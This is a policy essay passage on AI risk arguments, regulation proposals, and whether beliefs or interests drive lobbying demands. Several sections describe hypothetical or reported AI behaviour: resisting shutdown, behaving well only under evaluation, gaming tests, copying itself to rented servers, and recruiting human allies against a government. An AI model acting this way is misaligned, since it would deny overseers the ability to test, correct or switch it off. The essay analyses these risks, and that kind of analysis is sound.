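Tarsney explains the second premise with a line borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Survival, money, information and open options help with nearly every goal, so agents with very different goals may all seek them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

Simple arithmetic shows why people find it persuasive that an AI agent would avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent could end up with any of four outcomes, and we know nothing about which it likes best. Being switched off leads to one of them, while staying on lets it choose among the other three, so the odds are three to one that it would rather stay on. If staying on gave it a thousand outcomes to choose from, only about one agent in a thousand would prefer to be off. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved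 theorems of roughly this kind for agents that maximise rewards.

Thorstad's main objection is that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Someone who meets an old woman at a kerb could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. The bad options outnumber the good one, but that doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to choose one of them. Training similarly shapes an AI's goals, though imperfectly.

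Thorstad then challenges the counting argument with its own reasoning. The thought experiment replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. Dreamland offers many outcomes, so by the same arithmetic most agents would choose to go there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what a real agent would do.

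Wanting some power is also different from wanting all of it. Most people would like more money, but few rob banks and hardly any try to rule the world. The argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe depends on agents caring so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the prediction that AI agents will seek power, but also finds limits to it. Sometimes one cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones. The prediction is stronger when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which almost any agent with goals would have reason to seek. It is much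 weaker in a world of many strong rivals, where seizing power is dangerous. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

The premise is therefore a good reason to test whether a particular system resists shutdown, but a poor basis for predicting that it will.

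### Checking may fall behind

Safety researchers fear that a model could learn in training to behave well only when it is being tested, simply because doing so leads to high scores. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced pollution only then, but engineers had installed that software on purpose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but it came out before the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into computers. Christiano told the Toronto audience that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator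 wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

The problem could quickly get worse if AI systems take over designing their successors, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Each generation might then arrive before people had understood the previous one. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Christiano also thought that no single current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hoped that AI systems would work out a solution during the explosion, which would mean relying on systems that nobody can fully check to develop the methods for checking them.

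### Failures that nobody can reverse

Safety rules usually improve after accidents, but only if people are still in charge afterward. When a plane crashes, for example, investigators may find a cracked part in the wreckage, and airlines then replace that part in every other aircraft that has it.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts on the obvious objection to fears of losing control, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Safety researchers disagreed most strongly, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.71 for people in industry and 2.93 for academics. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted responded, and no more than about ten of them were safety researchers, so the 1.29 average is weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think.

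Christiano's doubts about the off switch are partly political. A system trying to stay on could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. This is plausible for a very capable system, but a less capable one that copied itself onto rented servers would still need someone to keep paying for them.

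People might also lose control of AI slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. No system escapes in this scenario, and people may still be able to switch the systems off. But once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on them, switching them off could do so much damage that nobody is willing to do it.

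Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument, which Thorstad reproduces, has six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use.
4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This grows until humanity has lost all its power.
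6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the total risk is 26 per cent. At 50 per cent for each step, it is 1.6 per cent. A person can therefore doubt the conclusion without rejecting any single step, but even 1.6 per cent is far more than regulators would accept from a nuclear power station.

### Which premise supports which demand

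Accepting part of the argument is enough to support some of the rules that safety researchers want.

| Demand | Main reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended | A model that recognises a test may pass it |
| Independent audits | Developers can miss problems, or prefer not to find them | Auditors depend on access that developers control |
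| A working shutdown procedure | A system may gain from staying on | It does not reach copies on other people's computers |
| Limits on automated AI research | Capability may rise faster than people can check it | It is hard to separate such research from ordinary programming |
| Licences for the most capable models | After an irreversible failure, punishment comes too late | Officials need a reliable way to tell safe models from unsafe ones |
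| A ban on superintelligence | All four premises, and a belief that nobody yet knows how to build it safely | It fails if one capable country stays out |

The third premise makes tests look both more necessary and less reliable. Someone who thinks models might soon detect every test has little reason to be satisfied with required tests, and will probably want audits of the training process or a ban. This helps explain why the most worried researchers often dismiss rules that moderately worried ones have spent years fighting for.

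A pre-release test also needs consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require models to be tested by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. With too few staff, CAISI would in practice only advise developers. Under a licensing rule, the developer would have to wait for a licence before releasing the model.

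Safety researchers have given limits on AI research higher priority as AI systems do more of it. In November 2026 Christiano said that the leading companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". Part of his reason was that if China stole a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He therefore wanted the pause to last until companies could protect their models and research secrets.

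### Misuse by people

People can worry about theft without picturing AI as an agent, and the same is true of many other dangers that safety groups raise. If someone asks a model how to make a virus more infectious and it explains this well, it has done what its user wanted. A more obedient model would make this danger worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents takeover and misuse as a dilemma, in which a powerful system that doesn't share its makers' goals might take over, while one that does could serve the wrong person.

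The two dangers nevertheless support many of the same rules. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network is useful if either a criminal or the model itself might start the attack. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and security against theft also help with both dangers. Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown, and limits on AI systems that improve themselves, make sense mainly if AI is seen as an agent. Open-weight models are a harder case. Publishing one makes misuse easier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly agentic system.

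A group that believes AI may escape human control can campaign mostly on misuse. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised the best-known public statement on extinction from AI. Its lobbying arm, CAIS Action Fund, lists four priorities in *Action Fund Policy Priorities*: American chip manufacturing, control over where advanced chips go, malicious use, and international cooperation. Loss of control is not listed separately. The group's requests include a registry of cutting-edge chips, chips that stop working in unauthorised countries, and "know-your-customer" reports from companies that provide advanced models. When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, the group spoke of protecting "U.S. leadership and global stability", according to its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*. Legislators who think of AI as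 a weapon or a national asset could agree to nearly all of this without believing that AI could ever have goals of its own.

### A ban, binding standards or disclosure

People worried about catastrophe have made stronger public demands since 2023. In a letter that March, the Future of Life Institute asked only for a temporary pause, and no leading developer complied. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed the statement, which was easier to support because it proposed no rule.

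On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute released another short statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who also complained about AI that imitates humans.

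The signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The text allows both readings because it does not specify who would decide that scientists agree or who would enforce the prohibition.

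In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based that figure on the 5 per cent who supported the current unregulated development, but people can oppose unregulated development without opposing superintelligence.

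The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, has worked out what a ban would involve. It believes that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that the United States and China would sign first. Its main terms are:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
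- Training with more than 10^22 operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and an international body can pause it.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000, must move to a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Countries may respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

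These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the computation that the treaty would allow, and California's disclosure law applies only from a hundred times the treaty's limit. MIRI wants low limits because better algorithms get more out of the same computation, so a limit that is safe today might not be safe in a few years. But with limits this low, a ban on superintelligence would also stop companies from training many ordinary commercial models. The treaty permits narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis, and allows exemptions for some specialised training.

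Whether the treaty is worth it depends mostly on the probability of disaster. If catastrophe is the most likely outcome, giving up better chatbots is a small sacrifice. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent might still want strict rules, but would have to weigh them against the medicines that more capable AI could help to find, and against the danger that an attack on a Chinese data centre starts a war. MIRI responds that governments frightened enough would attack even without a treaty, and that inspections and a dispute process would give them alternatives. It doesn't expect countries to adopt the treaty straight away, so it suggests that the two governments start by tracking chips and telling each other about large training runs.

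A second group wants the government to set binding standards without prohibiting the technology. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the CAIS Action Fund and 19 other organisations asked Congress for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and a national minimum that states could exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). In their view, voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". ARI's own conditions for a federal law, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, are slightly softer because they call for standards "not set by developers alone", which leaves developers some part in writing them.

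The Future of Life Institute and MIRI's Malo Bourgon also signed the September letter. People who want a ban can still support a weaker rule that they think would help. Other signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. These two groups could support audits because they distrust companies' claims about their own products, whatever they think about superintelligence.

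Others prefer to begin with transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have written this approach into law. Developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules later. This is a sensible way to regulate something that few officials understand, and it places little burden on developers. Its weak point is the fourth premise, because learning from incident reports works only if smaller failures come before the irreversible one and legislators act on them in time. A disclosure law can also become an excuse to do nothing more. When a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026, safety advocates called it too weak, and Hashim warned in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that it could block stronger rules.

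### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who work on discrimination, surveillance or artists' pay wish safety researchers would talk about something else. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors made this complaint in their reply to the pause letter, as did a 2023 *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate problems, but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

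*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the objection's causal claim. One version holds that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention from the harm AI is already doing. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract money, people would not necessarily care less about biased hiring software.

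Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate problems such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

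Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Not every experiment included all three questions, but the third and largest did. Its participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. They expected the two kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

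The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though there was only weak evidence of this in the third. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the expected impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and there was no such fall in the third experiment.

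The experiment described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about discrimination. Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real readers have seen such headlines for years. A questionnaire also lets people rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them.

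A Senate committee with one free afternoon, a foundation with a fixed budget and an editor with one reporter on AI all have to choose what to focus on. The stronger version of the objection is about such institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point, and cites a rival argument that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

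Work on catastrophic risk is certainly well funded. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. That donation alone doesn't show that work on bias lost anything, because the donor might never have funded it. A better test would compare grants, committee hearings and regulators' staff for each kind of harm before and after 2023, to see whether one grew at the other's expense. Such a trade-off is perhaps most likely in legislative time, though the EU has addressed both fundamental rights and loss of control in one regulatory system.

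The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms AI causes today could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust recordings or news reports would struggle to respond to a pandemic, or to the kind of confusion that Christiano expects a rogue system to spread.

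Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the scenario to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. Safety groups that take this advice may win more supporters. But voters angry about lost jobs or their children's chatbots may be satisfied with laws on those problems, and such laws would do little to stop a system from escaping control.

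## Do beliefs produce the demands, or do interests choose the beliefs?

A safety group that campaigns on jobs because that message tested better than one about extinction has chosen its message to suit a demand it already had. Lobbyists of every kind do this, so their motives are hard to identify. A trade association that calls AI a tool might oppose licences because it believes that description, or it might use the description because it makes licences sound unreasonable.

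### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that beliefs produce the demands. Someone concludes that AI is an agent, realises that it might resist being switched off, and asks for shutdown tests. A more cynical explanation is that groups choose beliefs that suit their interests, meaning the money, jobs or power they stand to gain or lose. A company that would lose money under a rule looks for a picture of AI in which the rule makes no sense, and may come to believe that picture.

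Beliefs and interests may also shape each other. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might take a job at a safety organisation, and after a few years the salary, colleagues and donors would make it harder to change their mind. A trade association doesn't have to convince its lobbyists that AI is a tool if it can hire people who already think so. The lobbyists could all be sincere, and the association's interests would still determine what legislators hear from them.

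Beliefs can matter a great deal even when everyone has the same interests. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, recall the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, which overtook a crew of American firefighters who all wanted to live but understood the fire differently. The men who died kept their equipment and tried the techniques they had been trained in. The foreman dropped his tools and lit another fire, which cleared a patch of ground where he was safe as the larger fire passed.

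The same paper has an example that seems to support the view that interests choose the beliefs. In the decades after the Second World War, Americans used the phrase "resource recovery" for both recycling and burning rubbish. The recycling industry gained nothing from incinerators, so it promoted "resource recovery and recycling" instead, and then expanded rapidly. But the recyclers probably also believed that recycling was better. When a group's beliefs and interests agree, as they usually do, its choice of words cannot show which came first.

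### The Harvard study

The replies to the White House's 2025 request for advice on its AI plan are the largest collection of evidence on who asks for what. Carvão and colleagues, who worked at Harvard, had a language model read all 10,068 of them. It put each sender into one of three groups and chose a main and a secondary worldview from a list of six:

- Accelerationists want speed, fewer rules and a competitive industry.
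- Responsible AI advocates want fair, transparent and accountable systems.
- Open AI innovators want open-source models and shared data.
- Safety advocates want to prevent long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public interest AI supporters want to protect rights, consent and equal access.
- National security hawks see AI as a strategic asset.

Carvão and colleagues first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed about 99 per cent of the time on the type of sender and about 85 per cent on the worldview. They chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, gave it extra rules for ambiguous cases, and corrected a few mistakes by hand. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake, and the researchers give no similar figure for agreement with human readers.

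| Group | Replies | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | A fixed list of large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and Uber |
| Small Tech | 249 | Other technology companies and venture capital firms |
| Civil society | 9,318 | Individuals, non-profits, universities, governments, trade associations and companies outside technology |
| Discarded | 485 | Replies that were vague, off-topic or not serious |

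"Civil society" is an odd label for a group that includes the US Chamber of Commerce and PepsiCo alongside civil rights organisations and thousands of private citizens. Carvão and colleagues' contrast between industry and civil society is clearer in the 45 replies they read closely themselves.

Among the large companies, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards accelerationism, while IBM, Microsoft and Intel sounded more like responsible AI advocates. Anthropic was the main safety advocate. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and one, True Ventures, called impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, though it was a central concern for the civil rights groups.

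Smaller companies often described AI in terms of their own trade. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, warned that AI was giving unskilled attackers the abilities of a hostile state. Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, wanted the government to release at least 50 valuable data sets. Commercial interest easily explains both positions, but the companies' work could also shape their beliefs. People who deal with hacking all day may sincerely come to see AI as a tool for hackers, without thinking about sales.

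None of this shows that worldviews cause demands, because the worldview labels already include demands. The instructions to the model defined an accelerationist partly by support for deregulation. They listed "export controls" as a typical phrase of a national security hawk and "regulatory frameworks" as one of a responsible AI advocate. The model was therefore likely to label a letter accelerationist because it asked for fewer rules, so the finding that accelerationists want fewer rules repeats part of the definition.

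The White House's request also gave everyone a reason to mention American leadership, and the instructions told the model to treat that theme as a sign of a national security hawk.

The six labels also leave out the creative unions' picture of AI as a copier. The model assigned no valid second worldview to 463 replies. Many of these described AI's use of creative work as theft, and some called for AI development to stop. The instructions were to put comments about consent and creators under "Public Interest AI", so an illustrator angry about training data could get the same label as a lawyer fighting police face recognition.

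Carvão and colleagues put their data online, so somebody could try a better study design. One team would label each letter using only its claims about AI's nature and abilities, and another using only its requests to the government. If the first team's labels predicted the second team's, the study would at least show a link between claims and requests that had been measured separately.

### The European consultation

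In 2020, while preparing the AI Act, the European Commission held a public consultation in which it asked about worries and demands separately. It received 1,216 replies, including 505 from organisations based in the EU. The Commission asked respondents to rate six concerns, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 to 5. It also asked how important it was to have six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

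| Type of organisation | Average concern about AI | Average importance of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than everyone else and cared less about mandatory rules, although they still rated such rules as important. This is consistent with beliefs leading to demands, but also with interests leading to both.

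Two further patterns slightly favor the explanation based on interests. Businesses were less worried, and wanted looser rules, in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, where they had more to gain from selling AI. From the countries with the weakest sector to those with the strongest, their concern fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 and their support for mandatory rules from about 4.4 to 4.1. But companies in countries with a stronger sector may also have known more about AI and worried less for that reason.

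Technology companies were about 0.4 points less worried than other businesses, though that gap could be due to chance. Both groups wanted roughly equally strict rules, with technology companies scoring 4.06 and other businesses 4.22. If worry alone determined companies' demands, the less worried ones should have wanted clearly weaker rules.

Asking separate questions avoids the circularity of the Harvard labels, but the same person usually filled in both halves of the form. A lobbyist who wanted light rules had a reason to give the concerns low scores. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and none of the six concerns was about AI escaping human control, so it provides little evidence about the beliefs that matter most to safety researchers.

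### What people in the field say

People may speak more freely when they are not asking for a law. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, 13 of whom took part both times. They also analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter users to find the topics that kept coming up. In this material they identified three debates:

- The debate about method is over how AI gets its abilities. In one picture experts write rules for it, and in the other its abilities emerge from large amounts of data and computing power.
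- The debate about mind is over whether an AI system is more like a tool or a coworker.
- The debate about morality is over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

A position in one debate does not determine positions in the others. Anthis and colleagues, for example, suggest that the idea of emerging abilities may make people fear unpredictable systems but also encourage investors who hope for unplanned abilities.

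When the researchers asked who was responsible for AI's harms, interviewees most often blamed the data. They also tended to leave hard choices, such as whether to favour accuracy or fairness, to other people and institutions. One said that ethics and profit never conflict because nobody will buy AI they cannot trust, a belief that suits the interests of anyone who sells AI. But some developers blamed developers for bias, even though this made their own work harder. Interests seem to influence what people believe without determining it.

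Anthis and colleagues borrow the idea of "resonance" from research on social movements. According to this idea, a frame spreads when it fits people's experience, culture and interests. This would explain how interests can favour some pictures of AI without anyone lying, since groups repeat whichever of the many circulating pictures suit them. But the researchers warn that their method cannot support strong claims about causes. They found their interviewees through events on LinkedIn and spoke to them only in English.

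*Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026) reports 40 interviews that Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng conducted, 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. They looked for "imaginaries", publicly shared visions of a future that people want to bring about or prevent. The Chinese interviews covered only industry and universities, because China has few independent groups working on AI and the journalists they approached declined.

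American technology companies publicly presented AI as a key technology of the future. Inside the companies, employees talked about particular kinds of models and described them more modestly. Many interviewees also found it hard to separate their own opinions from their employer's position. This is direct evidence that a company's public framing of AI can differ from what its staff believe.

Surveys and interviews of this kind show which beliefs and demands go together. Comparing particular cases can sometimes rule an explanation out.

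### Demands outside a group's material interest

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, although its members stood to gain no pay or work from it. Narrow self-interest therefore cannot explain the endorsement, but sincere worry about AI might. But an endorsement takes little effort, and a union that helps other groups with their bill can expect help with its own.

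A demand is better evidence of belief when the person making it loses something by making it. Anthis and colleagues interviewed someone they call Erik, who worked for a company that had the chance to automate a university's scholarship decisions for a government. He blocked the project and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea. He gained nothing obvious by doing so, but the story is his own, and people like to describe themselves as principled.

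Richter found that American non-profits often oppose the industry that helps fund them. Their funding gives them a reason to keep quiet, so their criticism is probably sincere. But they also need credibility with other supporters, and nobody can see the criticism they chose not to publish.

This comparison can show that a group wants something its immediate interests do not explain, but not which belief led to the demand. It also provides little evidence about why the group makes its other demands. A union might back a bill on catastrophic AI risks out of conviction and still fight for digital replica payments because its members need the money.

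### Similar firms with different beliefs

Different beliefs might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar businesses, made such different requests in 2025, but the companies also differ in other ways. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Anthropic then attracted staff, customers and investors who liked its reputation for caution, and it would risk losing them if it became careless. In this case, a belief seems to have created an interest that now helps sustain the belief.

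Three investors in start-ups allow a closer comparison. Andreessen Horowitz, True Ventures and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, all advised the White House in 2025. The General Catalyst Institute saw a large role for government. It wanted officials to work with companies more closely than ever and to bring AI into community college teaching. Andreessen Horowitz mainly wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone. True Ventures asked for limits on developers' liability.

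All three nevertheless wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states, whose separate rules are expensive for small companies to follow. Their shared interest predicts this central demand well, and their different outlooks may explain their other demands. But three firms are a small sample, and they may have copied the argument from one another.

### Similar beliefs with different demands

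Andreessen Horowitz calls AI a tool to argue against rules for developers. Richter found American academics, non-profits and journalists calling it a tool for nearly the opposite reason. They wanted to correct the idea that AI acts by itself, so that the law would hold people responsible for what it does. One interviewee compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing on its own.

Groups that picture AI as a race also make different demands. In the United States, they usually argue that regulation would let China win. German officials, industry associations and non-profits described a race between the United States and China to Richter's team, but some concluded that Europe should compete through good regulation, which other countries might copy as they had copied its privacy rules. This difference may reflect interests, since German companies have less of a lead to protect than American ones,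 and it may also reflect Europe's tradition of stricter regulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has warned for many years that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Both men believed that superintelligence was possible and would matter enormously, but Altman set out to build it while Yudkowsky wanted to prevent anyone from doing so. Anthis and colleagues think warnings often go wrong in this way. When a campaigner says that the world needs strict rules because superintelligence is coming, investors remember only that it is coming.

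Cases like these don't show that people's interests decide whatever their picture of AI leaves open, because two people who agree about what AI is may still disagree about how likely a disaster is or how much to trust governments. They may also agree less than they seem to. When both call AI a tool, one may be thinking of a hammer, whose faults anyone can see, and the other of a pacemaker, whose faults only an expert could find.

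### Beliefs that change while interests stay fixed

If a group's beliefs and then its demands changed while its interests stayed the same, the change in beliefs would probably be the cause. OpenAI's move from voluntary partnership to mandatory tests in 2026 is not a clear case, because the rogue AI incidents that summer also gave the company more to fear from courts, customers and its own staff. Events that change what a company believes about AI usually also change what it stands to lose.

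Experiments can avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of the same thing, so the groups have much the same interests on average, and any difference in their answers comes from the descriptions.

In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave people a short text about rising crime in an imaginary city, which described crime as a beast in one version and as a virus in the other. Readers of the beast version were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to suggest catching and punishing criminals, while readers of the virus version were more likely to suggest social reforms. *From tools to thieves* and many other papers cite this result as evidence that metaphors change people's views on policy.

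The finding has not held up reliably. In 2014 the linguist Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four similar experiments, adding a version of the text without either metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's opinions beforehand. The metaphors made no difference. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with updated materials and found an effect again. If a single word does change people's views on policy, the effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the experiment. It would probably be weaker in professional lobbyists, who have thought about their subject for years.

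Most of the evidence on metaphors for AI is about trust. *From tools to thieves* collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most into 20 types. About 10 per cent compared AI to a tool and another 10 per cent to a brain. Only 57 people, or 0.5 per cent, compared it to a thief, the image that creative unions use most.

People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Age, sex, race and use of AI accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and measures of how warm, capable and human the metaphors made AI sound added another 6. The metaphors people choose reveal something about their attitudes, but leave most of the variation in trust unexplained. People also chose their own metaphors, so someone who already distrusts AI may call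 it a thief for that reason. The survey measured trust and willingness to use AI, but not views on laws.

Other experiments confirm that descriptions can change beliefs about AI. Allison Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that portraying language models as machines, tools or companions affected which mental capacities people thought the models had. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about catastrophe raised participants' estimates of AI's capacity to cause one. But people who come to believe that AI is more dangerous may still not want a particular law, and an experiment would have to measure support for that law to find out.

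A German survey covered both beliefs about AI and views on its regulation, though it was not an experiment. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with a representative sample of 1,506 people in June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. The model estimated that 48 per cent of people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable thought the EU's planned rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 per cent of those who strongly disagreed.

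In this survey, beliefs about AI's danger were associated with how strict people wanted the law to be. Fear of losing control was almost unrelated to whether they wanted legal requirements for AI at all, because about 90 per cent did and there was little variation to explain.

The direction of cause is still uncertain. Cremaschi and colleagues assumed part of it in advance, for example by allowing political preferences to influence opinions about AI but ruling out the reverse. Fewer than a quarter of the respondents had heard of the EU's rules, so many of those who called the rules too weak may only have been expressing unease. Still, most people who answer a telephone survey have no AI company to protect or donors to please, so interests are less likely to explain the link between their fear of AI and their support for strict rules than they would be among lobbyists.

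## Is AI a tool or an agent?

A survey can show that people who fear losing control of AI want stricter laws, but it can't show whether their fear is justified. That depends on what AI systems do when nobody is directing them, and far more evidence on this appeared in 2026 than in earlier years. People still interpret the evidence differently, partly because "agent" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

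### Three meanings of "agent"

When software companies advertise an "agent", they usually mean a product that takes many steps without asking for approval. For example, a customer tells it to plan a trip, and it compares flights, books one and fills in the visa form. By this definition, a washing machine is also an agent, because it fills, heats, drains and spins after someone presses one button.

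Safety researchers use "agent" to mean a system that pursues goals. One test is to block the system's usual route to a goal and see whether it looks for another. A washing machine with a blocked hose stops and displays an error code, while a dog that finds the kitchen door shut may try the window.

Lawyers and moral philosophers often use "agent" to mean a being that bears responsibility, one that can understand a rule, give its reasons for breaking it and deserve punishment. A dog is not an agent in this sense, so if it eats a neighbour's dinner, the neighbour complains to the owner. Likewise, an AI system could take hundreds of steps alone and pursue a goal ingeniously without being something a court could sensibly fine or imprison.

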